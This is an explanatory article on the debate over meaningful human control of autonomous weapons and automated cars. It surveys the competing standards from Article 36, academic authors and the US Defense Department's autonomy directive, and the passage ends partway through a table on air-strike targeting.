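# Meaningful human control in defence, autonomous weapons and driving: how the versions differ and why they have not converged

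## What meaningful human control is and where the phrase is used

Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep a sufficient kind of control over machines that act without step-by-step human commands. Campaigners coined the phrase in 2013 for weapons that pick their own targets. Philosophers and engineers later applied it to automated cars, and a smaller literature extends it to surgical robots and to software that advises doctors. Nobody has settled what counts as sufficient, so each community has worked out its own version, either an interpretation of the phrase or a different standard with the same purpose. The US military, for example, prefers its own wording.

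All the versions start from the difficulty that the machine goes on acting after the last human command. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a briefing for diplomats from a British non-governmental organisation working on weapons law, illustrates this with the sensor-fused weapon, a munition that armies already had. A commander sets the search area shortly before launch. After release, the weapon's sensors scan that area for anything that fits a programmed profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the weapon homes in on the first match and detonates. The commander has some control, having chosen the weapon, the place and the moment, but does not know which object the weapon will hit, and a tractor or a school bus also has a warm engine. Someone therefore has to decide how much control the human must keep, and over what.

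A driver who switches on a system that steers and brakes is in a similar but milder position. The driver can still grab the wheel, but for the next few seconds the car's path depends on software that engineers wrote long before and on whether the driver is paying attention.

### Weapons that select targets

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Super aEgis II, a sentry robot. The Reaper drones that Britain was flying in 2013 fall outside the definition because their crews commanded each weapon release from the ground. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and a fairly simple sensor can be enough.

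The US Department of Defense put nearly this definition into its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Review 2023 US Policy Autonomy Weapons Systems* (2023) found that the directive's 2023 replacement kept the definition, dropping the word "human" before "operator" but defining an operator as a person. Diplomats at the United Nations have since added "identify" to the definition. In their draft of December 2025, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), the weapon can "identify, select, and engage" a target, and it still counts as autonomous if a human operator set the parameters of the target beforehand. Read literally, that would seem to include the sensor-fused munition. Article 36 did not count such munitions as fully autonomous in its 2013 briefing, which used them as a lesson from existing practice and maintained that nobody had yet fielded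 a fully autonomous weapon.

Some definitions of autonomous weapons also settle part of the argument in advance. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control, so they lack that control by definition. Under the American definition, a weapon can be autonomous and still leave humans with all the control that the policy requires.

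The dispute is about autonomy in a weapon's critical functions, which are selecting a target and attacking it. Hardly anyone objects to autonomy in navigation, such as a drone flying itself home when it loses its radio link, but a drone that chooses which lorry to hit has autonomy in a critical function. The list of critical functions varies a little. According to UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also counted acquiring and tracking a target.

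People in the field also sort weapons by where the human stands in relation to the "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing:

- With a human in the loop, the weapon does not fire until a person acts. The Reaper works this way.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*, describe human-supervised defences that shoot down incoming rockets and missiles when there are too many threats at once, and they report that many nations used them.
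- With a human out of the loop, nobody steps in after activation. The sensor-fused munition is in this position from the moment of release.

Whether a person is in the loop is a poor measure of control, though. Article 36 imagined a person who presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on and has no other information. That person is in the loop but controls almost nothing. Conversely, a commander who sends a munition over a small, fixed area for a short time may know quite well what it could strike, even if they cannot correct its choice of target. Much of the later argument is therefore more about what the human knows and can foresee than about whether a human presses the button.

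### The law on attacks, and who answers for harm

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to these weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) lists the duties that matter most for an attack. The rule of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, so a munition that misidentifies a school bus as an armoured vehicle and strikes it has hit a protected object. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. An ammunition lorry may be a lawful target on an empty road but an unlawful one beside a full hospital. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as waiting until a market has closed.

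Each of these judgements depends on circumstances. Article 36 pointed out that the same object may be a military objective at one time and place and a civilian object at another. A heat signature does not show which it is. Somebody has to make that judgement at some point, and it becomes more out of date the longer the weapon operates alone and the wider it roams. But Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), which introduced the phrase, conceded that IHL neither explicitly prohibits autonomous weapons nor explicitly requires meaningful human control over every attack.

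The other worry is about responsibility gaps, cases in which a machine causes harm and no human can fairly be held responsible. Suppose a partly automated car meets a situation it cannot handle and returns control to the driver a second before a crash. The driver has no time to react, the engineers could not have foreseen that exact situation, and the regulator had approved the design. Abbink and colleagues trace such cases to the speed of the machines, to software that even its designers struggle to understand, and to the number of people and organisations involved in building and running them. They also warn against overrating control, because less human involvement does not always produce a gap and can improve safety, for example by avoiding crashes caused by drunk drivers.

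### Levels of automation in cars

SAE, the American society of automotive engineers, drew up the standard scale of driving automation for cars. It runs from Level 0, where the human drives, to Level 5, where the system drives everywhere. At Level 1 the system helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both at once, as when a car keeps its lane and its distance from the car ahead on a motorway, but the human must supervise throughout. At Level 3 the system drives under set conditions, and the human must take over on request. At Level 4 the system needs no human on standby within its limits, as with a driverless taxi confined to one city.

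Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, groups these levels more coarsely, with shared control at Levels 1 and 2, "supervised autonomy" at Level 3, and full operational control by the system above that. The term "supervised autonomy" can mislead, because the driver's duty to supervise constantly applies at Level 2, not Level 3. This duty makes human control at Level 2 difficult, because the driver is formally in charge but has little to do, and the attention that supervision requires may drift.

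Calvert compares the SAE scale with a scale for weapons that Noel Sharkey devised in 2016. Both run from full human control to full autonomy and describe what the human and the machine each do. People introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate to raise a separate question, which is how much control humans should have.

### How the phrase spread

Before the phrase "meaningful human control" was in use, a group of robotics and arms-control experts warned of the loss of human control over weapons in a 2010 statement from Berlin. The first version of the US Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09* took effect on 21 November 2012 and set a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". In April 2013 Article 36 published *Killer Robots*, which demanded meaningful human control over individual attacks. That November it published a briefing for delegates to the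 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular arms such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the member states held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then created a Group of Governmental Experts, which has continued the talks since. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published an account of meaningful human control with two conditions: tracking (the machine responds to the relevant human reasons) and tracing (its behaviour leads back to a person who understands it and their own responsibility for it). From 2019, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, and later Simeon Calvert and colleagues, adapted these conditions to drivers, vehicles and traffic in their work on automated driving.

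Later writers are sometimes unclear about this order. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) credit the concept to the two philosophers in the introduction and to Article 36 some pages later. UNIDIR credited Article 36 the year after the event, and the dates leave little doubt that Article 36 came first.

States took to the phrase faster than to the idea of banning autonomous weapons outright. UNIDIR reported that at the CCW's May 2014 meeting, many states welcomed it as a basis for discussion, while others thought it needed more study. Abbink and colleagues suggest several reasons for its appeal: a requirement of control leaves room for some autonomy in weapons, which a ban does not; people without technical training can understand it; and it let delegates avoid an old dispute about where automation ends and autonomy begins.

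That ease also left the phrase ambiguous, as UNIDIR noticed within about a year. Article 36 had asked for control over individual attacks, but people were already leaving out "over individual attacks", so it was unclear whether the control applied to the weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. UNIDIR also found two incompatible ideas of control in use, which meant that people could endorse meaningful human control and still disagree about whether a given weapon was under it. Some took control to mean an operator who monitors the weapon and makes every critical decision. Others held that good design could provide control without a human approving each strike, provided the system worked reliably and predictably.

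### What each community has to produce

Disarmament campaigners and diplomats need a treaty rule. Article 36's *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014* (2014) asked for a new legal instrument that would oblige states to keep meaningful human control over individual attacks and so prohibit weapons that operate without it. Such a rule must be short enough to write into law and broad enough to cover weapons nobody has built yet. Governments that distrust one another must also accept it, because the CCW group works by consensus. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair told delegates in a United Nations (2026) transcript. In November the treaty's review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation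 despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate binding law. After more than a decade, the campaigners have a process and much agreed language but no treaty rule.

Armed forces need weapons policy and doctrine to tell their own people what they may build, buy and use. The current US Department of Defense text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets policy and assigns responsibilities for developing and using autonomous functions in weapons. The department's summary lists human judgement as a requirement, along with care in use, compliance with the law of war and proven performance under realistic conditions. A ministry can issue such a document without asking any other government, and can rewrite it when its needs change. But engineers, testers and commanders who are trying to field a weapon have to be able to use the document, and the ministry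 has no reason to write a standard that would rule out systems it intends to keep.

Driving researchers aim to turn meaningful human control into a method for designing and evaluating vehicles. An engineer comparing two designs for a lane-keeping system, for example, wants to know which leaves people in better control, preferably before either is on the road. Calvert describes work that breaks the problem into the driver, the vehicle and the traffic around them, and scores how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. These people include the car's designers and the regulators who approve it. Such a method needs far more detail than a treaty article could hold, and researchers can revise it with each new paper because it does not need to be ratified.

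The three communities overlap. The handbook that Abbink and colleagues introduce covers weapons, cars, medicine and decision-support software. One of its editors, Daniele Amoroso, has written on the control of weapons, and another, Mecacci, has worked on cars. Although the communities share a phrase, a starting problem and some authors, Calvert's 2025 paper reports that the various interpretations have led to "an apparent divergence rather than convergence for application".

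Drawing on earlier scholarship, Calvert does describe a basic consensus, at least for weapons, that the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, that users must have accurate information, and that humans must be able to intervene in time. That seems too hopeful as a description of governments' views. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the UN group's final text affirms the need for human control and judgement, but that its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed in a round of changes that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on.

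Researchers also disagree on whether the variety of versions is a problem that needs fixing. Calvert proposes common principles and a generic framework for any autonomous system. Abbink and colleagues present their handbook as a collection of perspectives and do not aim to unify the debate or settle on one notion of control.

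## Article 36's demand for human control over each attack

Article 36 first made its demand as a criticism of British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, told the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence had taken a different position in a doctrine note two years earlier. The note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports each find to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" from there to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and that this would be entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of humanitarian law. In *Killer Robots*, Article 36 replied that a promise of "human control" was too vague to settle the matter. Somebody sets the parameters of a mission even for a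 fully autonomous weapon, so on the loosest reading every weapon is under human control.

The organisation then listed three minimum requirements. First, the operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why any specific object has been suggested as a target, the mission's objectives, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that area. Second, a person must take a positive action to start the attack. Third, the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

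Most of the difficulty is in the first requirement. A commander who releases a sensor-fused munition has not seen the object it will strike, so meeting the requirement depends on how much information is "adequate". Article 36 noted that people usually justify such munitions, and the guns that protect ships against missiles, by saying that the operator understands how the sensor works and limits where and for how long it runs. It complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how to set those limits, which could allow a move towards weapons with less and less human control.

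### Why the attack is the unit

Article 36 is named after a provision of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that obliges states to review new weapons. Article 57 of the same protocol obliges "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions to protect civilians. Heather Roff, then a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes, then Article 36's managing partner, infer from this wording that the drafters expected people to use their judgement on each attack. They make this argument in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for delegates to the CCW.

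Military planners distinguish the tactical level of individual engagements from the operational level of campaigns and the strategic level of the whole war. Roff and Moyes place meaningful human control at the tactical level because that is the lowest level at which somebody has to make a legal judgement. Suppose a general orders a fleet of armed drones to destroy the enemy's radars across a province over two weeks. Although a human gave the order and the radars are lawful targets, the general cannot know on the first day what will be next to the fortieth radar in the second week. On Roff and Moyes's account, the order does not amount to control over the attacks, and the drones may not proceed to another attack until a person has judged and ordered it.

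Article 36 accepted in 2013 that one attack may include several target objects. It argued that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely consideration of the target, the context and the likely effects. A salvo against a column of tanks on one road would presumably count as one attack. The same missiles searching for tanks across a whole district probably would not, although neither paper specifies where one attack ends and another begins. Roff and Moyes admit that the law does not set how close together the objects must be or how long an attack may last.

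This is a serious gap, since the whole demand rests on a unit of uncertain size. An army that wanted a wide-roaming weapon could call two weeks of strikes a single attack and formally comply. Roff and Moyes already address this problem, arguing that new technology may broaden the term "attack" until the law no longer constrains it, and that a requirement of human control should counter this. Their argument is somewhat circular, because they define control by the attack and then use control to limit what counts as an attack. It works better if information sets the limit, so that an attack extends only as far as one commander's knowledge of the place and time still holds. Their text supports that reading, because they object that a broader "attack" dilutes the information commanders have when they judge an attack and predict its results.

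Article 36 also had a moral reason for wanting a human, separate from the problem of stale information. The Ministry of Defence had written that proportionality and distinction were problems "difficult for a machine to solve", and expected suitable artificial intelligence in less than 15 years. Article 36 denied that proportionality could be solved this way, because nobody can state the point at which civilian harm outweighs military advantage. Each commander therefore has to make a moral judgement, and the law develops as people argue over those judgements. Article 36 also held that complying with the law has value only for someone free to break it, and a machine built to comply lacks that freedom.

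If that is right, better sensors will never remove the need for a person, and test results showing that a weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do would not overcome the objection. The argument would also do little to persuade anyone who values the law of war mainly for the lives it saves.

### What Roff and Moyes ask of the weapon, the user and the institution

Roff and Moyes start from two premises, that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that pressing a "fire" button on a computer's cue, without understanding, is not real control. To work out what control requires between these two cases, they look at technology in general. In their account, people use a tool to turn an intention into an outcome in some setting, and they control it to the extent that they understand the tool, the intended outcome and the setting.

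Their first element is that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. A reliable weapon also degrades gracefully, so that a fault does not become a catastrophe. A transparent weapon lets its operator find out what goals and reasoning led to its actions, through an interface designed for real users rather than an ideal user in a laboratory. Predictability depends on the surroundings as much as on the machine. UNIDIR had made a similar point in 2014 when it distinguished predictable actions from predictable outcomes. A weapon may do what its designer expected and still produce a surprising result in a city full of objects it was not designed for.

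The second element is accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. The third is timely human action and a potential for timely intervention. A person has to start the process while the information behind the decision is still relevant. Roff and Moyes accept that some systems will run faster than people can react, and they allow the intervention to come from "another system, process, or human", on a timescale from picoseconds to days. An automatic cut-off could therefore satisfy the intervention requirement.

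Accountability is the fourth element. It is partly preventive, since people who expect consequences behave differently beforehand. The main responsibility falls on whoever connects the information to the use of the weapon, but the organisations that built and supplied the weapon also bear some. Roff and Moyes think existing law can handle much of this as long as courts treat the weapon as a tool and not as an agent. They mention Roff's comparison with the marine mammals that navies use to locate mines. A handler who fails to train and care for the animal properly may be guilty of dereliction of duty, and the operator of an autonomous weapon might be in a similar position.

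These four elements involve designers and trainers before the fighting, a commander who judges during it whether the weapon suits a specific situation, and courts or superiors who deal with failures afterwards. All four are matters of degree. A commander is less able to foresee what will happen when a less predictable weapon operates in a more complicated place, over a wider area and for longer. Roff and Moyes do not say at what point the commander has lost control. They write that specifying what is sufficient "may be difficult in detailed terms" and that drawing the line will be a political decision.

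### A word left open on purpose

Roff and Moyes say that "meaningful" mainly signals that the concept needs further collective definition, and that diplomats who fixate on the word miss its purpose. They often write just "human control" with the same meaning. Article 36 was also flexible about the wording, and in a 2014 briefing it listed other terms for the same or similar ideas, including "appropriate" and "necessary" human judgement. These terms are close to the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which campaigners later treated as a rival.

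This openness made the phrase easy to adopt. After the CCW's first meeting on the subject in May 2014, Christof Heyns, whose report to the United Nations had called for a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons, told the Arms Control Association that there had been a lot of interest in keeping meaningful human control "over each attack". A US official replied that it was premature to consider where the discussions might lead. In its *Remarks prepared for the CCW debate on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2015), Article 36 observed that some states calling the concept vague also promised that their weapons would always be under human control. It said these states should be able to explain how they ensured this.

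Leaving the term undefined had a respectable precedent. UNIDIR pointed out that treaties on the law of war ban "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects" without defining either. But the comparison is limited, because those terms were already in binding treaties, while states were still deciding whether to accept any rule on human control. A government can hardly judge what it would give up by accepting a rule without knowing which weapons the rule covers.

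Article 36 (2016) conceded that its elements of meaningful human control did not immediately settle how much control is sufficient, and offered them as a framework for working that out. In the same paper, it proposed defining lethal autonomous weapons as those with elements of autonomy that lack the necessary human control, so the definition depended on the same unsettled question. Roff and Moyes acknowledged that designers had no agreed form of control to build towards, and that it might be unreasonable to expect responsible design without one. The UN group's drafts since 2024 have dropped the word "meaningful" and use "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

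UNIDIR asked early on what exactly people are supposed to control, and the answer makes a large practical difference. Control over the weapon system could mean careful testing and an off switch. Control over critical functions could require a person to choose every target, which would exclude the sensor-fused munition and most missile defences. Control over attacks falls between the two, because it lets the machine pick among objects as long as a person has judged the attack as a whole.

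UNIDIR also asked what would happen when an enemy jams the radio link, or when two well-equipped opponents fight at machine speed. These are the situations in which armed forces most want autonomy and a person has the least chance to intervene. Limits on a weapon's running time might help. One precedent is a 1907 Hague convention that restricts how long unanchored sea mines may stay active. But UNIDIR wondered whether operators would reactivate the weapon when its time ran out, and how anyone could verify that a weapon out of radio range had stopped.

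### The comparison with weapons already in use

The most damaging early criticism came from Horowitz and Scharre (2015), who accepted that humans should stay in control. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, their paper for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, tested the proposed definitions against what armed forces already do. They worried that the phrase, if left undefined, would become "an empty platitude", or lead to flawed policy if states wrote it into an agreement. They also argued that a definition that ruled out weapons nobody objects to would never win acceptance and would miss whatever is new about autonomy.

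They mainly criticised a standard proposed in May 2014 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an expert group whose members included Article 36's staff. It requires the commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the place under attack and to be able to respond to any changes after planning. The commander must also have time to deliberate about the target and the likely harm, and a means to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

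Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers have lacked a perfect live view of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a stone from a sling. Some modern attacks also fall short of Article 36's demand. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have seconds to decide, relies entirely on sensors and computers to know the target is there, and then leaves the missile to guide itself. At least 30 countries had defences that fire at rockets and missiles without a person approving each shot.

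The pilot physically does much the same as the person who presses a button when a light comes on, but Horowitz and Scharre argue that the pilot knows the weapon, the likely targets and the situation, and uses that knowledge to judge whether firing is lawful. They based their own definition on this difference: operators make informed and conscious decisions; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful; and design, testing and training give them effective control. They added that no one person needs the whole picture, which anticipates the military objection that control is spread over a chain of people. They preferred Article 36's "adequate" information to ICRAC's "full" awareness.

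The comparison with the sling is a sound objection to ICRAC's wording, because a standard that rules out the sling cannot explain what is worrying about a robot. It is a much weaker objection to Article 36, whose 2013 requirements did not include a power to abort. It also has a weakness of its own, since Horowitz and Scharre derive their standard from weapons in use, which can then hardly fail it. Long use shows that armies accept a weapon, but not that its operators have enough control. Existing practice also varies. UNIDIR named two weapons already in service that seek out targets without human approval of each one: the Harpy, which circles over a wide area, and the encapsulated torpedo mine. It drew on Scharre's own observation that few countries had chosen to deploy such weapons, although the technology was fairly easy to obtain.

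Horowitz and Scharre also identified a disagreement about the purpose of the phrase. Some people treat meaningful human control as a way to ensure that weapons comply with the existing law of war. Others want it as a separate principle, so that a weapon could obey every current rule and still be illegal. Article 36 is closer to the second group, although Article 36 (2014) maintained that existing law already implies human control over when, where and how people use weapons, so a treaty would spell out an old expectation. Horowitz and Scharre did not choose between the views. They asked what problem would remain if a weapon met every existing rule, and found three possible answers in the literature: nobody answers for a malfunction, nobody bears moral responsibility for a killing, or a weapon that is lawful when it works does enormous harm when it fails.

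### Amoroso and Tamburrini: different levels for different uses

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), start from those worries. They judged that the requirement was still "little more than an empty box". To give it content, they ask what the human is there to do, and find three roles in the main objections to autonomous weapons. As fail-safe actor, the human prevents a malfunction from leading to an attack on civilians or excessive harm to them. As accountability attractor, the human is someone a court can hold responsible if an attack breaks the law. As moral agency enactor, the human ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions about people's lives, including those of enemy soldiers.

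Amoroso and Tamburrini then reject the search for one formula that fits every weapon. They consider the Dutch government's approach too permissive, because it lets commanders exercise their control when they plan the mission, while a loitering weapon may still be searching long after conditions have changed. A strict rule for all weapons errs in the other direction, since it treats a system that shoots down rockets like one that hunts for targets among civilians. Their alternative uses a slightly modified form of Noel Sharkey's scale:

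- L1: a human selects the target and starts the attack.
- L2: a program suggests several targets and a human chooses among them.
- L3: a program selects the target and a human must approve it before the attack.
- L4: a program selects and attacks targets while a human supervises and can override it or abort.
- L5: a program selects and attacks on the basis of the mission set at activation, with no further human involvement.

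L1 to L3 all put a human in the loop but give that person different tasks. At L2 the operator has to compare targets, whereas at L3 they can simply agree to the system's proposal, and may do so without thinking. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore add conditions on training and design. Operators must learn the weapon's limits and the human tendency to overtrust machines. The system must explain why it proposes a target and present its data in a form people can understand. They concede that the deep neural networks of the time, whose inner workings are opaque to users, could not do this, so the more advanced weapons would have difficulty meeting the requirement even if a human approved every shot.

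If-then rules set the level of control that each use of a weapon requires. The conditions cover the mission (defensive or offensive, against people or objects, with targets planned in advance or found on the way), the setting (above all, whether civilians or friendly forces are present) and how the weapon operates (whether it loiters, learns or is part of a swarm). By default every weapon needs L1 or L2, and states can agree on exceptions internationally. A planned strike on a known target could go down to L3, since a human has already chosen the target and only needs to confirm that nothing has changed. Exclusively defensive systems could go down to L4. Loitering, learning and swarming are each reasons to require a level closer to L1 or L2, and none of the proposed exceptions allows L5.

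Germany's MANTIS, one of their examples, protects bases by shooting down incoming shells and rockets. A rule for it might require only L4 if the system fires only at projectiles, follows fixed programming from a fixed position, and operates in airspace free of civilian and friendly aircraft. At L4, the operator watches and can stop the system but does not approve each shot, because there would be no time. This covers all three roles. The operator can halt the firing if an aircraft strays in, the operator and the commander who switched the system on are identifiable, and the machine does not decide whether somebody lives, because it targets only projectiles. The rule also seems compatible with Article 36's unit of control, the individual attack, because successive rockets hardly call for different legal judgements.

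Suppose friendly aircraft start to use the same airspace. The defence might shoot them down. Horowitz and Scharre recount that early in the 2003 Iraq War, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two coalition aircraft and killed the pilots. The rule's condition no longer holds, so the default returns and a human has to select each target, which may be impossible during a rocket barrage. The base would have to keep aircraft away, accept a weaker defence, or rely on another exception that states had agreed beforehand.

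An automatic gun that guards the base's fence against intruders is also "exclusively defensive", so L4 might be enough under the 2019 wording. But Amoroso and Tamburrini require at least L3 for weapons aimed at people, even where no civilians are present, so that a human can check whether a soldier is wounded or surrendering. They apply this requirement to a South Korean sentry robot on the border with the North. The two exceptions therefore conflict for this gun, and Amoroso and Tamburrini later removed the conflict by limiting L4 to defences against objects.

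This proposal comes closer than earlier ones to something a lawyer or an engineer could apply, because it gives a definite answer for each specific use. But it depends on agreed facts about each use, such as whether an area is free of civilians, and an army at war may be the only party able to know them. Amoroso and Tamburrini call for transparency obligations and verification procedures but don't give details. They hoped that negotiable exceptions would reassure governments worried about losing systems like Israel's Iron Dome. They doubted that the CCW would take up a binding treaty soon, given opposition from the United States and other military powers. States may find the default harder to accept than the exceptions, since each would have to accept L1 or L2 for all its weapons before it knew which exceptions the others would grant.

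## The US weapons directive and control through military command

Amoroso and Tamburrini would start every weapon at a strict level of human control and let states negotiate exceptions. By contrast, the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 lets the amount of human involvement vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive covers how the department's own staff must design, test and approve autonomous weapons.

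The directive, released in November 2012, began largely as a safety document. Its aim, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, was to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on things nobody intended to hit. Possible causes of failure include human error, software bugs, lost communications and enemy cyber attacks. Article 36 worried instead that a weapon could work as its makers intended without a person controlling each attack.

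### The wording of the directive

The directive's key sentence requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The January 2023 revision kept this sentence.

"Judgment" is a looser requirement than "control", because a person can decide whether and how to use a weapon without being able to affect what it does afterwards. According to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs American legislators, the phrase does not require manual control of the weapon. It covers human decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, including a decision that the use is careful and lawful. A commander who launches a weapon that nobody can recall may have exercised all the judgement that the directive requires. The choice of noun matters less than the long dispute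 over it suggests, since Article 36 itself once listed "appropriate" human judgement as a term for much the same idea. The harder disagreement is about when somebody has to make the judgement and how much they have to know about the particular target.

The directive uses "appropriate" instead of "meaningful", a word that suggests a minimum below which human involvement does not count. A US government white paper of August 2018 described "appropriate" as a flexible term because there is no "one-size-fits-all" level of human judgement. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of one weapon. This flexibility suits a department that has both ship defences and bombers, but it makes the standard hard for outsiders to apply, since the department decides what is appropriate for its own weapons. Human Rights Watch complained that the 2023 revision left key terms ambiguous.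 "Meaningful" is no clearer, but under a treaty no government could settle its meaning alone.

The sentence also places the duty on design. The weapon must allow people to exercise judgement, and most of the rest of the directive covers how to ensure this. Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or request more input from an operator. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, and the armed services must provide training and doctrine that explain the weapon's limits. If the weapon's operating state changes, for example because its software has learned from new data, it must be tested again. These requirements do not oblige a person to supervise each attack.

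Senior officials then review the weapon, in addition to the legal and technical reviews required for every American weapon. Two under secretaries of defense (for policy and for research) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretaries for policy and acquisition and the vice chairman must approve it. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires this senior review for autonomous weapons that have not been through it before, and for approved ones whose algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures have changed substantially. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

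Many weapons with a good deal of autonomy never reach these officials, because the US Department of Defense exempts some autonomous weapons from the senior review and the directive treats others as semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that guides itself to an aircraft the pilot has picked out clearly fits, but it is unclear how large a "group" can be. Mark Gubrud argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2015 that weapons could hunt and attack by themselves under the "semi-autonomous" label and avoid certification. Article 36 had a similar difficulty with the size of an "attack", and in both cases a broad definition can leave the rule with little or no effect.

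Michael Horowitz, co-author of the 2015 paper on meaningful human control, was the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy when the revised directive came out. According to Breaking Defense, he told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and does not cover early science and technology work.

### The update ordered in 2026

The 2023 revision changed little. Horowitz called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and said the revision came when it did because a departmental rule requires directives to be reissued, updated or cancelled every ten years. The Arms Control Association thought the revision was meant to clarify the approval process and so help autonomous weapons get through it. Both accounts can be true, because a contractor who knows which officials must sign, and when, can move faster even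 if the standard stays the same.

The 2023 version of the directive was still current when President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) on 5 June 2026. The memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year afterwards. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, and no new version seems to have become public by early December 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described plans to put the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters by October 2027. It did not mention a new directive, although an article on that subject would not necessarily do so. A law for the 2024 fiscal year requires the department to report and explain any change to the directive to Congress within 30 days,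 and a later law requires it to tell Congress whenever it waives the senior review.

The memorandum gives some idea of what a new version might contain. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". Under it, AI systems should also "respect the chain of command", defined as the proper succession of people who hold authority. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, note that the memorandum makes the military chain of command accountable for the use of AI and gives no such role to outside regulators.

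NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that the military approved in April without announcing it. According to the doctrine, humans currently initiate actions. A new chapter on the future predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true if the chapter describes the future and the official described the present. The 2023 directive would permit either arrangement, provided the weapons passed their tests and reviews.

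*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the update go beyond drones and missiles and treat as a weapon the software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. This makes sense if the important decisions come well before a weapon's release, and earlier research on air strikes had found that they often do.

### Who decides what in an air strike

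Merel Ekelhof studied military targeting by interviewing and talking with more than 50 practitioners and observing exercises. In *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the ICRC's blog that gives her own views and not the organisation's, she argues that the debate has focused on the wrong person, the weapon's operator. She says participants ask whether the operator controls the weapon, and assume that operators of today's crewed weapons do. She tests that assumption on a routine mission in which an F-16 pilot drops a satellite-guided bomb on a military compound on a cloudy night with heavy rain. Planners expect little risk to civilians.

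| Stage | What happens | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Staff choose the compound, check that it is a lawful target, estimate civilian harm and recommend weapons | The commander, intelligence staff and legal advisers |
| Briefing | The pilot receives the coordinates, aim point, harm estimate and weather forecast | Planners, who decide what the pilot needs to know |
| Find | The pilot flies to where the bomb can reach the compound | Coordinates entered in advance |
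| Fix | The pilot would normally confirm the target, but cannot see it | The planners' earlier checks and the aircraft's systems |
| Track | The compound stays where it is | Nobody needs to decide anything |
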